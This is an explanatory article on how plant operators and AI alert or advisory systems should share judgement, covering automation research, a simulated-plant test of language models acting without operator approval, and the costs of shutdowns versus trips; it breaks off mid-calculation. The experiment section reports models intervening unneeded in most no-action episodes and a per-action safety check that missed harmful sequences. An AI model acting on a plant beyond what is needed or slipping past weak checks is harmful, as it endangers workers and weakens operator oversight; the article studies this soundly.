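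Abbas and colleagues, in Turin and Dublin, asked participants how well they understood the advice and how much they trusted it. They report that people who found the advice easier to understand tended to have higher SPAM scores, but they do not mention this link among those that remained significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The link also has the same weakness as the other SPAM results, because some of the SPAM questions were about the advice itself.

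Participants who said the exact figure from the reinforcement-learning model increased their trust also tended to trust the whole system more. This could become a problem if the diagnosis is wrong. A recommendation of 5.6 looks more certain than one of 4 to 7, but both depend on the same diagnosis, and the exact figure is not evidence that the diagnosis is right.

People's stated trust may not match what they do. Abbas and colleagues describe a participant who kept to the on-screen procedures and failed the task, yet gave the system a higher trust score than a participant who had relied on its advice. The researchers suggest that the first participant believed, in hindsight, that following the advice would have worked better. Everyone answered the trust questions after the last scenario, so the ratings may partly reflect how the scenarios had gone.

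Operators may also want to know why a system recommends one action over another. Researchers call this kind of explanation contrastive. An influence diagram is well suited to providing it because it compares the actions before recommending one. In the invented example, the screen could show that slowing the pump would reduce the chance of losing the tank from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent and would cost $5,000 in lost production. An operator who knew the plant had plenty of product in storage might reasonably choose to slow the pump.

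Mietkiewicz and colleagues propose adding a similar "What If" display showing the likely consequences of following a recommendation. It would help operators compare actions, but its forecasts would come from the same model as the advice. If the model mistook a stuck flow meter for a valve failure, the display could show a convincing recovery from a failure that had never happened. To spot the mistake, the operator would still need to see which readings led to the diagnosis and check them against others.

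## How should judgement be divided between model and operator?

Unlike an operator, a model can compare hundreds of readings every few seconds, and do it equally well at any hour. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, cites studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Asking operators to log the readings doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

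Operators, however, have information that the model lacks. They know that technicians are working on a standby pump, that one level gauge tends to stick in cold weather, and that a colleague outside has just smelled gas. Engineers can link a model to the maintenance schedule, but a smell or an odd noise reaches the control room only if a person reports it.

Operators also build a running picture of the plant. Bainbridge describes it as the results of earlier predictions and decisions, including what the operator plans to do next. This picture takes time to form, so operators on manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing.

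### Four functions to divide

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offer a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It separates gathering information, interpreting it, choosing a response and carrying out the response. A plant can automate each of these to a different degree. On a distillation column that is losing its cooling, the extremes might look like this:

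| Function | Little automation | Much automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The operator opens trends and calls a colleague outside | Software collects the readings and displays only the relevant ones |
| Interpreting | The operator works out why the pressure is rising | A model names the failed cooling pump and forecasts the time to a trip |
| Choosing | The operator decides whether to cut heat or feed | The system selects one response |
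| Acting | The operator moves the valve | The system moves the valve and reports that it has done so |

An anomaly score automates much of the information gathering and a little of the interpretation. The advisory system for the formaldehyde plant also selected a response but left the action to the operator. The safety instrumented system automates all four functions for one narrow decision that engineers can fully specify in advance.

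Companies often use a single scale instead. According to the trade magazine POWER, the automation company ABB has six levels, from zero for full manual control to five for an unstaffed plant, and an ABB manager put about 80 per cent of the company's clients at level one or two. A single number can't show that a plant has automated most of its interpreting but none of its acting.

The speed of the fault should largely determine who acts. Bainbridge argues that failures lasting only seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the plant if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. An operator can take charge if the process can safely run for several minutes while they work out what is happening. For these slower faults, it also matters whether the information needed to decide is in the sensor data or known only to the operator.

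Jamieson and Skraaning, who study nuclear operators, agree with Kaber that models based on stages of human information processing, such as the four functions, may not match what operators do in complex systems. For instance, an operator may change a flow partly to see how the plant responds, which combines acting with gathering information. The four functions are still a useful checklist for engineers who are about to automate something.

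### The model warns and the operator sees nothing wrong

Take the vessel from the earlier level forecast, with an alarm at 80 per cent, a trip at 90 and a gauge that now reads 70. Suppose that it holds 20 cubic metres. The flow meters show 50 cubic metres an hour going in and 44 coming out, but the level reading has not moved for ten minutes. A mass balance gives the change that the gauge should have shown:

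expected change = (inflow − outflow) × time ÷ volume = (50 − 44) × (10 ÷ 60) ÷ 20 = 5 percentage points

The difference between the expected and measured change, here 5 points, is called a residual. The system in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* reports a residual only when it exceeds twice its recent standard deviation. If the standard deviation here is normally 1 point, the residual is well above the 2-point threshold and the model raises an alert, while the operator sees a steady level and no alarm.

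| Explanation | What is happening | Check that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Process fault | Liquid is escaping through a leaking drain valve | A second level gauge also reads a steady 70 per cent, and a colleague finds flow in the drain |
| Faulty level gauge | The gauge has stuck and the vessel is filling | A second gauge, with its own connection to the vessel, reads higher and is rising |
| Faulty flow meter | The true flows match and the level is steady | A second level gauge agrees, the drain is dry, and another meter on the same line disagrees with the first |
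| Model error | A colleague is draining liquid to another tank for planned work, through a line with no meter | A second level gauge agrees, and the work permit or a radio call explains the missing liquid |

The operator should check the second level gauge first, because a stuck gauge is the most urgent possibility. An alarm that uses the stuck gauge will never sound, and if the vessel is filling at 0.5 percentage points a minute, it will trip 40 minutes after the true level passed 70 per cent. Ten of those minutes have already gone.

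If there is no second gauge, the operator can cut the inflow to 44 and keep the outflow constant. If the gauge has stuck, the vessel stops filling and the reading still doesn't move. Under any of the other explanations, the level and the reading both begin to fall by about 0.5 points a minute. The test reduces the feed by 12 per cent while it lasts, but it also removes the immediate danger of overfilling.

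The alert was useful even if the cause turns out to be planned draining. The model's arithmetic was right, and the operator could supply the one missing fact in a few seconds. An operator who dismissed the alert because the level looked steady would have been relying on the reading that was in doubt.

### The operator is worried and the model is silent

Suppose both flow meters read 50, the level gauge reads 70 and the anomaly score is normal. The operator notices that the level trace has lost its usual ripple and remembers that the same gauge stuck last winter. A colleague goes to check the sight glass, a transparent tube on the side of the vessel that shows the liquid directly.

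If the sight glass shows 85 per cent, liquid is entering through an unmetered route and the gauge has stuck. The model gave no alert because every reading it received looked normal. If the sight glass shows 70 per cent and the gauge follows when the operator changes the level slightly, the gauge is working and the operator's suspicion was wrong.

A model can also miss a fault that is visible in its readings, for instance if its training data came from a heat exchanger that was already fouled. The operator or an engineer can check for this by comparing today's readings with those from just after cleaning.

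The absence of an alert is evidence only against faults that would change the model's readings and that the model can detect. A flange could leak in a part of the plant without sensors, and the model would raise no alert. A model's record of being right for months is therefore a poor reason to overrule a field report.

### Why agreement can be misleading

When the model and the operator agree, their agreement should raise confidence only if they have separate evidence. Suppose that there is a 10 per cent chance that a vessel is overfilling. The model raises an alert in 90 per cent of cases when the vessel is overfilling and in 10 per cent when it isn't, so an alert makes overfilling nine times as likely relative to the alternative:

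odds after the alert = (1 ÷ 9) × 9 = 1, or a 50 per cent chance

If the operator then checks a separate gauge that is equally reliable, and it also shows overfilling, the odds rise again:

odds after an independent check = 1 × 9 = 9, or a 90 per cent chance

If the operator instead looks at the gauge that the model used, the chance stays close to 50 per cent, because the same fault would produce both the alert and the high reading. Asking a second model that uses the same gauge, or asking three colleagues to look at the screen, wouldn't help either.

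Separate instruments can also share a weakness. In Fairewinds' *How Accurate Are The Instruments in Nuclear Reactors?*, an interview published by a campaign group, one person recalls that three water-level instruments at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant sometimes differed by a foot or more, though all should have shown the same level. Each compared the water in the reactor with a separate column of water, and gas that collects in such a column can distort the reading. One person's recollection can't show how common this was. Operators can tell that something is wrong when the instruments disagree, but gas in all three columns could make them agree on a false level.

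The best check on a gauge reading uses a different physical principle or a different connection to the process. A temperature, a pump's power consumption or a colleague's view of the sight glass may be less precise than a second reading from the same kind of gauge, but it is less likely to be wrong for the same reason as the first.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Operators use their experience to question the model, but Bainbridge argues that automation gradually takes that experience away. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to people, so operators handle the unusual cases without the practice they used to get from routine ones.

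She gives the example of moving a process to a new target. An experienced operator gets it there smoothly with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Physical skills fade without use, so an operator who has watched an automatic controller for years may perform like a beginner when it fails. The operator also has trouble telling whether the swings come from the fault or from their own corrections. People usually take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than normal running would require.

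Bainbridge also argues that people retrieve knowledge of the plant less easily when they seldom use it, and that they acquire it only by trying things and seeing the results. She reports a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on operators who had learned under manual control, and that later generations would not have the same skills.

Automatic systems are also hard to monitor. Controllers can hide a developing fault by correcting for it, as the column's pressure controller did when the condensers lost cooling. If engineers install a computer because it makes decisions faster than an operator and takes more factors into account, the operator can't check each decision in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

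Predictive alerts could make the loss of practice worse. If a unit has ten upsets a year and five operators share the console equally, each handles about two. If early corrections prevent seven of the ten, each operator handles a full upset only once every 20 months on average. Operators still practise making early corrections, but they lose that practice too if the system makes the corrections itself.

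Bainbridge bases much of her case on general psychology. She cites studies comparing experienced with inexperienced operators, but no study that followed the same operators through years of automation and measured how much skill they lost. The research she cites on computer help is mixed. In one study, the help made performance worse because people still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's. In another, people controlled a single loop better by hand, but an autopilot gave better results in a complex cockpit simulator.

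In *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing*, Shahab, Destro and Braatz (2025) want operators to stay closely involved, even though they cite an industry survey that attributed about half of the deviations in such plants to human error, which automation is meant to prevent. They argue that people in a highly automated plant may have to step in only after the automatic system has failed, and may not know whether a malfunction or a cyberattack caused the failure.

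Bainbridge mostly recommends giving operators practice. They could control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that is impractical, train on a simulator. A very simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but fast, accurate reactions need a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she also recommends teaching general strategies for solving problems. She concludes that the plants that need manual intervention least may have to spend the most on training.

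### Does more automation make failures worse?

Researchers have tested part of Bainbridge's argument under the name "lumberjack effect", from the idea that taller trees fall harder. Under this hypothesis, a higher degree of automation, meaning that machines do more of the four functions, improves routine performance but worsens performance when the automation fails.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2013), Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues combined the results of 18 studies. They found that more automation went with better routine performance and lower workload, but also with poorer situation awareness and a larger drop in performance when the automation failed. Few of the studies involved professionals doing realistic work.

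In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), Jamieson and Skraaning tested licensed nuclear crews in a full-scale simulator. The crews carried out procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of automation. Situation awareness rose with more automation, and the researchers did not find the expected effects on workload or on performance after a failure. They concluded that the lumberjack effect may not apply to complex work.

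In 2020, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, raised five objections:

- **What failed:** A valve in the simulated plant failed, while the automation that guided the crews kept working.
- **Situation awareness:** The measure tested whether operators knew which readings were important, without testing whether they knew the current values.
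- **Operators' opinions:** The crews' own ratings of how far automation took them "out of the loop" did fit the lumberjack effect, but the researchers gave these ratings little weight.
- **Sample size:** Eight crews per condition may have been too few to reveal a difference.
- **Routine work:** The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare routine work with work after a failure.

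The first objection matters most for a plant. The experiment gives some evidence that professionals with more automation can still handle a plant fault while the automation works, but it can't show how they would cope if the automation misread the fault or stopped. Wickens and Onnasch were defending their own review, but they accept that the question remains open for complex workplaces.

Other studies also give reason to doubt that less automation is safer. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe et al. tested several levels of automation in a complex control task. Workload fell as automation increased, in both normal and disrupted periods, and participants' performance varied least at the highest level. A middle level gave much of the benefit and might cost less.

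Showing operators what the automation is doing may reduce the harm, but perhaps only for simple automation. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports benefits in two experiments where the automation controlled individual components, but not in a third where it carried out steps of a procedure. Advisory systems that begin to act on their own are more like the automation in the third experiment.

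### Retirements and recorded knowledge

Plants may lose experience faster through retirement than through lack of practice. In POWER's report on CERAWeek 2026, an energy conference, Ahmed Wafi of the automation company Schneider Electric estimates that about 40 per cent of plant operators will retire by the end of the decade. The report gives no source for this figure, and Schneider sells systems meant to help with the problem.

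Wafi recommends starting with a system that only gives advice, which engineers and operators review. The plant can then hand control to the system one loop at a time as confidence grows. He said Schneider's AI had cut trips in one oil company's separation unit by 25 per cent. Without the number of trips, it is unclear whether they fell from, say, 40 to 30 or from four to three, and the smaller fall could easily be luck.

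The ABB manager told the conference that a lack of trust, rather than technology, was holding back autonomous plants. Operators have good reason to be slow to trust systems whose suppliers rarely publish error rates.

Engineers can easily record some knowledge in a database, such as that a gauge sticks in cold weather or that a particular feed makes a column foam. In the same report, Bradley Fox, head of the nuclear software company Nuclearn AI, described a related use for AI, which can look for missing tasks when less experienced staff schedule the 15,000 or so activities in a nuclear maintenance outage.

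Skill is harder to record. Bainbridge warns that people who learn about a process in a classroom without practical exercises probably won't understand or remember much of it. A trainee can learn which valve to move from a written account of how a retiring operator steadied a column, but still has to learn how far and how quickly to move it.

Disagreements with the model would be a useful source of this knowledge. When an operator rejects an alert and turns out to be right, the plant could record the fact that settled the matter, such as an open drain or a known bad gauge. Engineers could use the record to improve the model, and trainees could use it to learn what experienced operators check, even after those operators have retired.

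### A language model in charge of a simulated plant

The loss of human practice would matter less if automation could also handle the difficult cases. Khalid Alhazmi, of the Saudi chemical company SABIC, tested this possibility in the August 2026 paper whose system checks residuals. Alhazmi put a language model in charge of abnormal situations on the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant, with no operator approving its actions.

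Software turned the measurements into a written summary with alarms, trends, residuals and the time left before each limit was reached. The model received this summary when a new alarm sounded and every two hours, up to 12 times in a run. Each time, it chose a cause from a list of 12 and one action to take. It could change a set point, switch on control loops that engineers had built in advance, start a prepared procedure, do nothing or shut the plant down. It could not move valves directly. A separate program checked each proposal against fixed limits and, for some actions, simulated the next six hours.

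Each of the 13 scenarios ran three times with different measurement noise, for a total of 39 episodes of up to 48 simulated hours. Five scenarios needed no intervention, five always caused a trip under basic control, and three changed the product's target composition in a way that basic control could not follow. For comparison, Alhazmi also ran engineered control, which had the extra loops switched on from the start.

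| Control | Episodes within safety limits, of 39 | Trips | Named the right cause at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic control | 24 | 15 | Not applicable |
| Engineered control | 39 | 0 | Not applicable |
| Claude Sonnet-5, high reasoning effort (the main test) | 39 | 0 | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet-5, low reasoning effort | 38 | 1 | 82% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | 2 | 77% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | 0 | 74% |

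The main model avoided all 15 trips, but so did a simple rule table that followed ordinary practice, such as cutting production when the pressure became critical. Both could switch on the extra loops, which were enough to prevent the trips. The experiment therefore didn't include Bainbridge's hardest case, a fault that engineers have prepared no remedy for.

The model did much better at diagnosis. In the 15 episodes that tripped basic control, it named the right cause every time, while the rule table did so twice. However, the rule table reacted to alarm limits and was not designed for diagnosis. The scoring was also generous, because an answer counted as correct if the model gave it at any point in the run, even if it later gave a different one. Accuracy was lower when Alhazmi counted only the final diagnosis. A correct diagnosis is still useful because the maintenance crew then knows what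 to repair.

The model's performance also depended on what engineers put in the summary. In one scenario the plant had to change its product composition, and the summary listed the target beside the measurement without calculating the difference. The model took no action in any of the three runs, and the product stayed 13.6 percentage points off target. When Alhazmi added the difference to the summary, the model corrected the product each time. The engineers who design the gathering stage can therefore determine the outcome of the later stages.

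The models often acted when they should have waited. Across all four configurations, they intervened in 42 of the 60 episodes that needed no action. One of these interventions led to a trip. GLM-5.2 diagnosed a compound fault when the disturbance would have corrected itself and no reading was near a limit. It made a series of changes that emptied a vessel and tripped the plant after 16.5 hours.

The other two trips came from wrong diagnoses. Sonnet-5 at low effort misdiagnosed a feed composition problem as a sticking valve. GLM-5.2 correctly identified a composition problem, then changed its diagnosis to a loss of feed that had not happened.

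In all three failures, the safety check had approved every action the models took. It examined one action at a time, so it could miss a harmful sequence. It also used the same simulation that the models could consult before proposing an action. That simulation did not include the actual disturbance, so the check's approval could add little. When Alhazmi removed the check from the main configuration, the plant still stayed within limits in all 39 episodes. He takes this as evidence that the model's own decisions were sound, but it also means the experiment barely tested whether the check could stop a dangerous decision.

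The main model's success also had a drawback. In the episodes that tripped basic control, it ran one of the reactant feeds about 19 per cent lower than engineered control did. On a real plant, some of that reduction would mean lost production.

Alhazmi did not compare the model with human operators, so the results can't show whether it would do better or worse than a trained crew. He also introduced no sensor faults, although "sensor fault" was one of the diagnoses available to the model. The simulated plant had no maintenance crew, field reports or gauges with a history of sticking, and information from these sources is operators' main advantage.

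The experiment provides reasonable support for letting such a model interpret an upset and propose a response, but weaker support for removing the operator's approval. The model acted at most once every 15 minutes, which would usually leave a person time to review each proposal, and an operator could have questioned GLM-5.2's reason for changing a plant that was nowhere near a limit. Approval would help only if the operator checked the proposal against separate evidence, and automation bias makes that less likely as the system's record improves.

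The scoring also treated an orderly shutdown as a failure, just like a trip. None of the 156 episodes under the models' control ended in an orderly shutdown, so the experiment gives no evidence about whether a model can recognise when a plant should stop.

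## When is a normal shutdown better than running on?

An operator who believes an alert can try to correct the fault, cut the load, begin a normal shutdown, trip the plant by hand or run on. Running on may end in an automatic trip at a bad moment. A normal shutdown is usually gentler on the plant than a trip, but it takes hours, loses production and leads to a restart, and restarts have a poor safety record.

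### Stopping an ethylene plant

An ethylene plant heats hydrocarbons in furnaces until they break into lighter gases, then compresses, chills and separates the gases. Dinh, Wang and colleagues, in *Study of Flare Minimization Opportunities during an Ethylene Plant Shutdown*, divide the shutdown of such a plant into three stages:

1. Operators reduce the feed and run down the stock of material in the vessels.
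2. They shut down the equipment.
3. They drain the remaining liquid, release the vapour and purge the equipment with nitrogen.

A trip skips the first stage of a normal shutdown, so the equipment stops with most of its contents still inside. Some parts lose their heat or cooling at once while others stay hot or cold, and pressure can build wherever gas can no longer escape. In the simulator experiment by Simonson and colleagues, one operator had to make about 120 control moves by hand after a refrigeration compressor tripped, while excess gas burned in the flare. In a normal shutdown, operators can spread such moves over hours, and managers can bring in extra people beforehand.

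Normal shutdowns also send gas to the flare. *Optimization of Shutdown Procedures of Olefin Plants* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2017) treats recovering the liquid and vapour left in the equipment as the main problem. Their university, Lamar, claims in *Flare minimization* that its simulations generally cut flaring in start-ups and shutdowns by more than half. The claim rests on the group's own records, and the method depends on planning. An alert that arrives days ahead could leave time for this, but in a trip there is no time to plan before the gas starts burning.

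The plant then has to start again. *Olefin Plant Flare Minimization Via Dynamic Simulation and Optimization* gives figures for a plant that makes 1.2 billion pounds (about 540,000 tonnes) of ethylene a year. A typical start-up may flare about 2,270 tonnes of ethylene, or a day and a half's output. The flare would release about 7,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, 3.4 tonnes of nitrogen oxides, 18 tonnes of carbon monoxide and 45 tonnes of highly reactive organic compounds.

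The emissions figures look like estimates rather than measurements, because burning 98 per cent of the ethylene would produce almost exactly that much carbon dioxide and leave about 45 tonnes unburned. They are also for a start-up, which follows either kind of stop, so they can't show how much more a trip would flare than a normal shutdown. But they show that stopping for a false alert causes large emissions even if the shutdown goes perfectly.

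### Stopping a gas turbine

The Holland Board of Public Works (2021), which runs a gas-fired heat and power station in Michigan, keeps separate written shutdown procedures for its turbines and for the steam generators that use their exhaust heat. When a gas turbine shuts down normally, the load comes down first and the generator disconnects from the grid. The turbine then keeps burning some fuel as it slows. A contributor to the engineers' forum thread *Abnormal Speed* says a turbine burning natural gas should be able to slow to below 20 per cent of full speed before the control system ends a normal fired shutdown.

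A trip closes the fuel valve immediately. The compressor keeps spinning and pushes much cooler air over blades that were at full working temperature a moment earlier. The surface of the blades shrinks faster than the metal beneath it, and repeated strain of this kind eventually causes cracks.

*Factors influencing maintenance intervals for gas turbines*, from the engineering research organisation TWI, says that a trip from full load uses up as much of a turbine's capacity to withstand repeated heating and cooling (its cyclic life) as eight normal starts. By that rule, a turbine that starts 50 times a year and trips from full load five times wears as if it had started 90 times. TWI gives no source for the rule and notes that manufacturers differ in how they convert starts and trips into maintenance intervals.

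The operator may be able to make a trip less damaging by cutting the load first, but a small cut may not help much. TWI says that in a plant without a steam cycle, running at 80 per cent load lowers the turbine's inlet temperature by as much as 10 per cent. Where exhaust heat also drives a steam turbine, the controls keep the inlet temperature high, so the load has to fall to about 70 per cent before the cut makes much difference.

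The wear from a trip is only part of its cost. EPRI, the power industry's research institute, lists the costs of frequent starts and stops as extra maintenance, more failures, longer outages and inefficient fuel use. It warns that these costs vary by plant, depending on factors including component thickness, how fast operators change the load, water chemistry and the plant's age. A company therefore can't assume that another station's trip cost applies to its own plant.

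| | Normal shutdown | Trip |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling and pressure | Operators bring both down in steps | Heat or fuel stops at once; parts of the plant cool unevenly |
| Material inside | Operators can run down, drain and purge it | Most of it stays where it was |
| Flaring | Some, which planning can reduce | Potentially heavy, with no time to plan |
| Equipment stress | One ordinary cycle | For a gas turbine at full load, as much as eight normal starts |
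| Staffing | Managers can bring in extra people | Whoever is on shift |
| Restart | From a state the procedure describes | After finding the cause and dealing with what remains inside |

### What a stop can leave behind

*Management of Change*, a bulletin from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB), describes a 1998 power failure at a refinery's coking unit, which turned tarry oil into coke in large drums. One drum was only partly full. Power returned after two hours, but the unit had no steam for another ten. Meanwhile, the oil in the pipes between the furnace and the drum cooled and began to solidify. When the steam came back, operators could not get it into the drum by the normal route.

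A plant can also be dangerous long after it stops. CSB describes a distillation column at First Chemical in Pascagoula, Mississippi, that had been out of use for five weeks in 2002 but still contained 1,200 gallons of mononitrotoluene, a raw material for dyes and rubber. Steam leaking through manual valves heated the liquid until it decomposed and exploded, injuring three workers. CSB recommends that plants keep monitoring temperature and pressure in equipment on standby and decide in advance when to empty it. A model trained only on normal running would be a poor choice for this monitoring, because it would flag an idle column's ordinary readings as unusual.

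Even a planned shutdown that follows the normal sequence can go badly wrong. On 26 April 2018, workers at the Husky refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, were shutting down a fluidised catalytic cracker for maintenance. CSB's *Factual Investigative Update* records that they stopped the hydrocarbon feed at 5:40 am and then used steam to clear the unit. Two vessels exploded at about 10 am. CSB's *Final Report into 2018 Husky Superior Refinery Explosion and Asphalt Fire* reports 36 injured workers and about $550 million in damage.

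The cracker circulates hot powdered catalyst between a side holding hydrocarbons and a side holding air. During the shutdown, workers relied on a slide valve to keep a barrier of catalyst between the two. Wingard says in *Husky Investigation Update* that the valve had normal wear from constant use and may not have been designed to maintain that barrier. CSB had found a similar problem at a refinery in Torrance, California. Another Husky update, *Factual Investigative Update*, says that about 16 square inches of a slide valve there had worn away over six years, so catalyst could flow through it even when it was fully closed.

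In six years of normal running, the valves in the FCC unit at the Husky Superior refinery had not had to do what the shutdown required. *FCC Unit Explosion and Asphalt Fire at Husky Superior Refinery* (Yersiz, 2023) puts safeguards for such transitions first on the CSB's list of safety issues. An operator who shuts down a plant because of an alert may also need equipment to do something it seldom does in normal running, and the fault behind the alert may be in that equipment.

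### Where the start-up figures come from

The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) states that process safety incidents happen five times more often during start-up than during normal operations. It also states that half of refinery incidents happen during start-ups, shutdowns and other infrequent events, but both figures are older and vaguer than they appear.

CSB takes the "five times" from a 1995 guideline by the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry body, which cites a 1992 list of large property losses compiled by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan. It is unclear whether the figure compares totals or hourly rates. CSB also says CCPS found that most incidents happen during start-up. This is hard to reconcile with CSB's other figure, which attributes only half of incidents to start-ups, shutdowns and all other infrequent events combined.

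The "half" comes from Chemical Processing's *Tame Your Transient Operations*, a 2010 article by two ExxonMobil engineers. CSB calls it a study of the refining industry, but the article presents no new data. It says that a typical refinery or petrochemical plant spends less than 10 per cent of its time in "transient operations" and has at least 50 per cent of its incidents then, and it cites three papers that I. M. Duguid published in 1998. If the shares were exactly 10 and 50 per cent, the hourly rate of incidents in transient operations would be nine times the rate at other times:

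(50 ÷ 10) ÷ (50 ÷ 90) = 9

The article defines transient operations broadly, including planned and unscheduled shutdowns, emergency actions, runaway reactions and leaks. A leak that begins during steady running could therefore count as an incident in a transient operation. It is unclear whether Duguid counted leaks this way.

*Analysis of Past Incidents in the Process Industries* (Duguid, 2008) reports on a later database of 1,000 incidents, 45 per cent of which happened when the plant was not in normal operation. The share was between 37 and 50 per cent in each period from the 1940s to 2005. Duguid nevertheless suggests telling operators that the figure is over half. His published tables combine start-ups, shutdowns and other abnormal running, so they can't be used to compare different kinds of stop.

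These figures are good reasons to take care during a start-up. They don't show whether a normal shutdown is safer than a trip, because a start-up follows both and the "half" includes both. If anything, they are a reason not to stop a healthy plant, since doing so adds an unnecessary start-up.

### Counting planned shutdowns and trips separately

Jarvis and Goddard (2017), in *An Analysis of Common Causes of Major Losses in the Onshore Oil*, Gas & Petrochemical Industries, come closer to separating the two. They are insurance engineers who reviewed 100 fires and explosions from 1996 to 2015, each of which cost more than $50 million. Their percentages and counts give this breakdown:

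| What was happening at the plant | Losses |
|---|---|
| Normal running | 36 |
| Maintenance | 17 |
| Start-up | 19 |
| Switching between pieces of equipment | 9 |
| Other infrequent work | 2 |
| Planned shutdown | 0 |
| An unplanned event: power failure (4), equipment trip (2), loss of steam (1) or loss of cooling water (1) | 8 |
| Another abnormal situation, such as a blockage | 9 |

None of the losses happened in a planned shutdown, and eight followed unplanned events. That favours planned shutdowns, but how strongly depends on how many of each there were, which Jarvis and Goddard do not report. If planned shutdowns and unplanned events were equally common and equally dangerous, the chance that all eight losses would follow unplanned events would be 0.5⁸, or about 0.4 per cent, so the difference would be unlikely to be luck. If they were equally dangerous but only one in five was a planned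 shutdown, the chance would be 0.8⁸, or about 17 per cent, and luck would be a reasonable explanation.

Only two of the eight losses followed an equipment trip. A power failure can disable cooling, pumps and instruments as well as stop the plant, so some of the danger afterwards is unrelated to the abrupt stop. The period also ended before the Husky explosion, which cost enough that including it would have put at least one loss in the empty row.

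A shutdown prompted by an alert is hard to class as planned or unplanned. CCPS's *Guidelines for Process Safety During the Transient Operating Mode* distinguishes normal, unscheduled and emergency shutdowns, and it classes an abnormal operation that ends with a normal shutdown procedure as unscheduled. Jarvis and Goddard count unplanned shutdowns as abnormal events. If an operator follows the normal shutdown procedure after an alert, the shutdown would therefore probably count as unplanned in their data, even though the physical steps are the same as in a planned one.

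Better figures may be hard to find. *The Hazards of Transient Operations* (Clarke, 2022) extended the insurers' review to 140 losses, but its percentages come from the earlier analysis. An expert interviewed in Chemical Processing's *What Is the Best Way to Manage Transient Operations* knew of no one who keeps general statistics on shutdowns or start-ups. *Understanding and managing the risk during transient operations* (Vaughen, 2020) reviewed more than 50 incidents in start-ups and shutdowns and found that people had made quick decisions without adequately understanding the hazards. Incident reviews can show what went wrong, but they leave out the shutdowns that went well.

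The argument for a normal shutdown over a trip is therefore mainly physical. A normal shutdown leaves less material inside the equipment, cools it more slowly and gives operators more time to think. This argument is reasonable and probably right for most plants, though the accident statistics add only a little support.

### How much can the operator do in the time?

| Lead time | What it usually allows | Example |
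|---|---|---|
| A minute or two | An automatic trip, or a trip by hand just before it | The shut valve on the distillation column |
| 10 to 20 minutes | A quick check, a correction, a load cut or a trip by hand | Steam pressure at Port Arthur |
| Several hours | Field checks, then a normal shutdown if it starts early enough | Husky's cracker, still shutting down more than four hours after its feed stopped |
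| Days | A repair with the plant running, or a shutdown with people, parts and storage ready | The plugged tube at Reliance |

These shutdown times are rough, and a small unit may stop much faster than a refinery cracker. The operator can complete a normal shutdown only if it fits in the lead time left after they have noticed the alert and decided to believe it. If the shutdown takes six hours and only two remain, they can't finish. Starting may still be worthwhile, because reducing feed and heat often relieves the fault, but the plant may trip partway through, and the written shutdown steps assume that it won't.

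When there are only minutes to act, tripping the plant by hand can be better than waiting for an automatic trip. The operator may be able to cut the load first, warn the units that depend on this one and get people away from the equipment. A manual trip still stresses the plant and leaves material behind, but the operator chooses when it happens.

Correcting a problem while the plant is running can be more dangerous than shutting it down. Clarke describes an explosion at the Williams plant in Geismar, Louisiana, on 13 June 2013. A distillation column there had two reboilers, heat exchangers that boil the liquid at the column's base. The original design used both at once. Williams added valves so that workers could isolate either one for cleaning while the plant kept running. The valves could also cut off a reboiler from its pressure relief.

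When a fault develops slowly, the operator can use the time to find out whether the proposed correction is safe. In one accident, the hot-water flow through the working reboiler was falling, and a supervisor decided to switch to the clean one. That reboiler had been idle for 16 months, and propane had leaked into it unnoticed. Three minutes after hot water began to flow through it, the trapped propane expanded and burst the vessel. Two people died, and the site stayed shut for 18 months. There was no written procedure for the switch and no sign that it had to happen that morning.

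### A claimed seven-day warning

With a week's notice, a plant could plan almost any normal shutdown. The AI company MakinaRocks says in *Emergency Shutdown Prediction* that its models predicted anomalies in a polypropylene reactor up to seven days ahead. The models work like the anomaly scores described earlier. MakinaRocks says the predictions greatly reduced costs and safety risks.

The company does not name the plant or say who received the alerts. It also doesn't say whether anyone stopped the reactor, how long before the predicted failure they stopped it, or what they found inside. "Up to" seven days may be the best case out of many. This is a vendor's claim that its model gave early warning, and it includes no evidence that a warning led to a well-judged stop.

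Alerts that led to less drastic action are documented in more detail. At Port Arthur, operators cut the steam to less important equipment and kept the compressor running. At Reliance, technicians flushed the tubes of a faulty flow transmitter. Neither case shows whether an alert can justify a normal shutdown, where a wrong decision is much more expensive.

The inspection would be the most useful part of any account of a shutdown prompted by an alert, because stopping the plant, like a successful correction, prevents the event that would have proved the alert right. If inspectors find a cracked blade or a blocked line, the operator probably avoided something worse. If they find nothing, the alert may have been false, or the fault may have disappeared when the plant cooled. A company that reports only the inspections that found a fault will make its model look better than it is.

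### Stop, check or continue

A simple calculation can show which option costs least on average. Suppose an alert has a 44 per cent chance of being right, like the red alerts from the hypothetical hourly model, and a normal stop costs 1 unit, an unexpected stop 4 and a check 0.02. These costs are invented, and a unit might be a few hundred thousand dollars at one plant and several million at another.

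The symbols are:

- *p*, the chance that the alert is right (0.44)
- *N*, the cost of a normal stop (1)
- *U*, the cost of an unexpected stop (4)
- *C*, the cost of a check (0.02)
- *q*, the share of real faults that trip the plant before the check ends

Assume for now that every real fault eventually trips the plant if nobody acts, that a check always gives the right answer, and that a normal stop always avoids the trip. The average costs are then:

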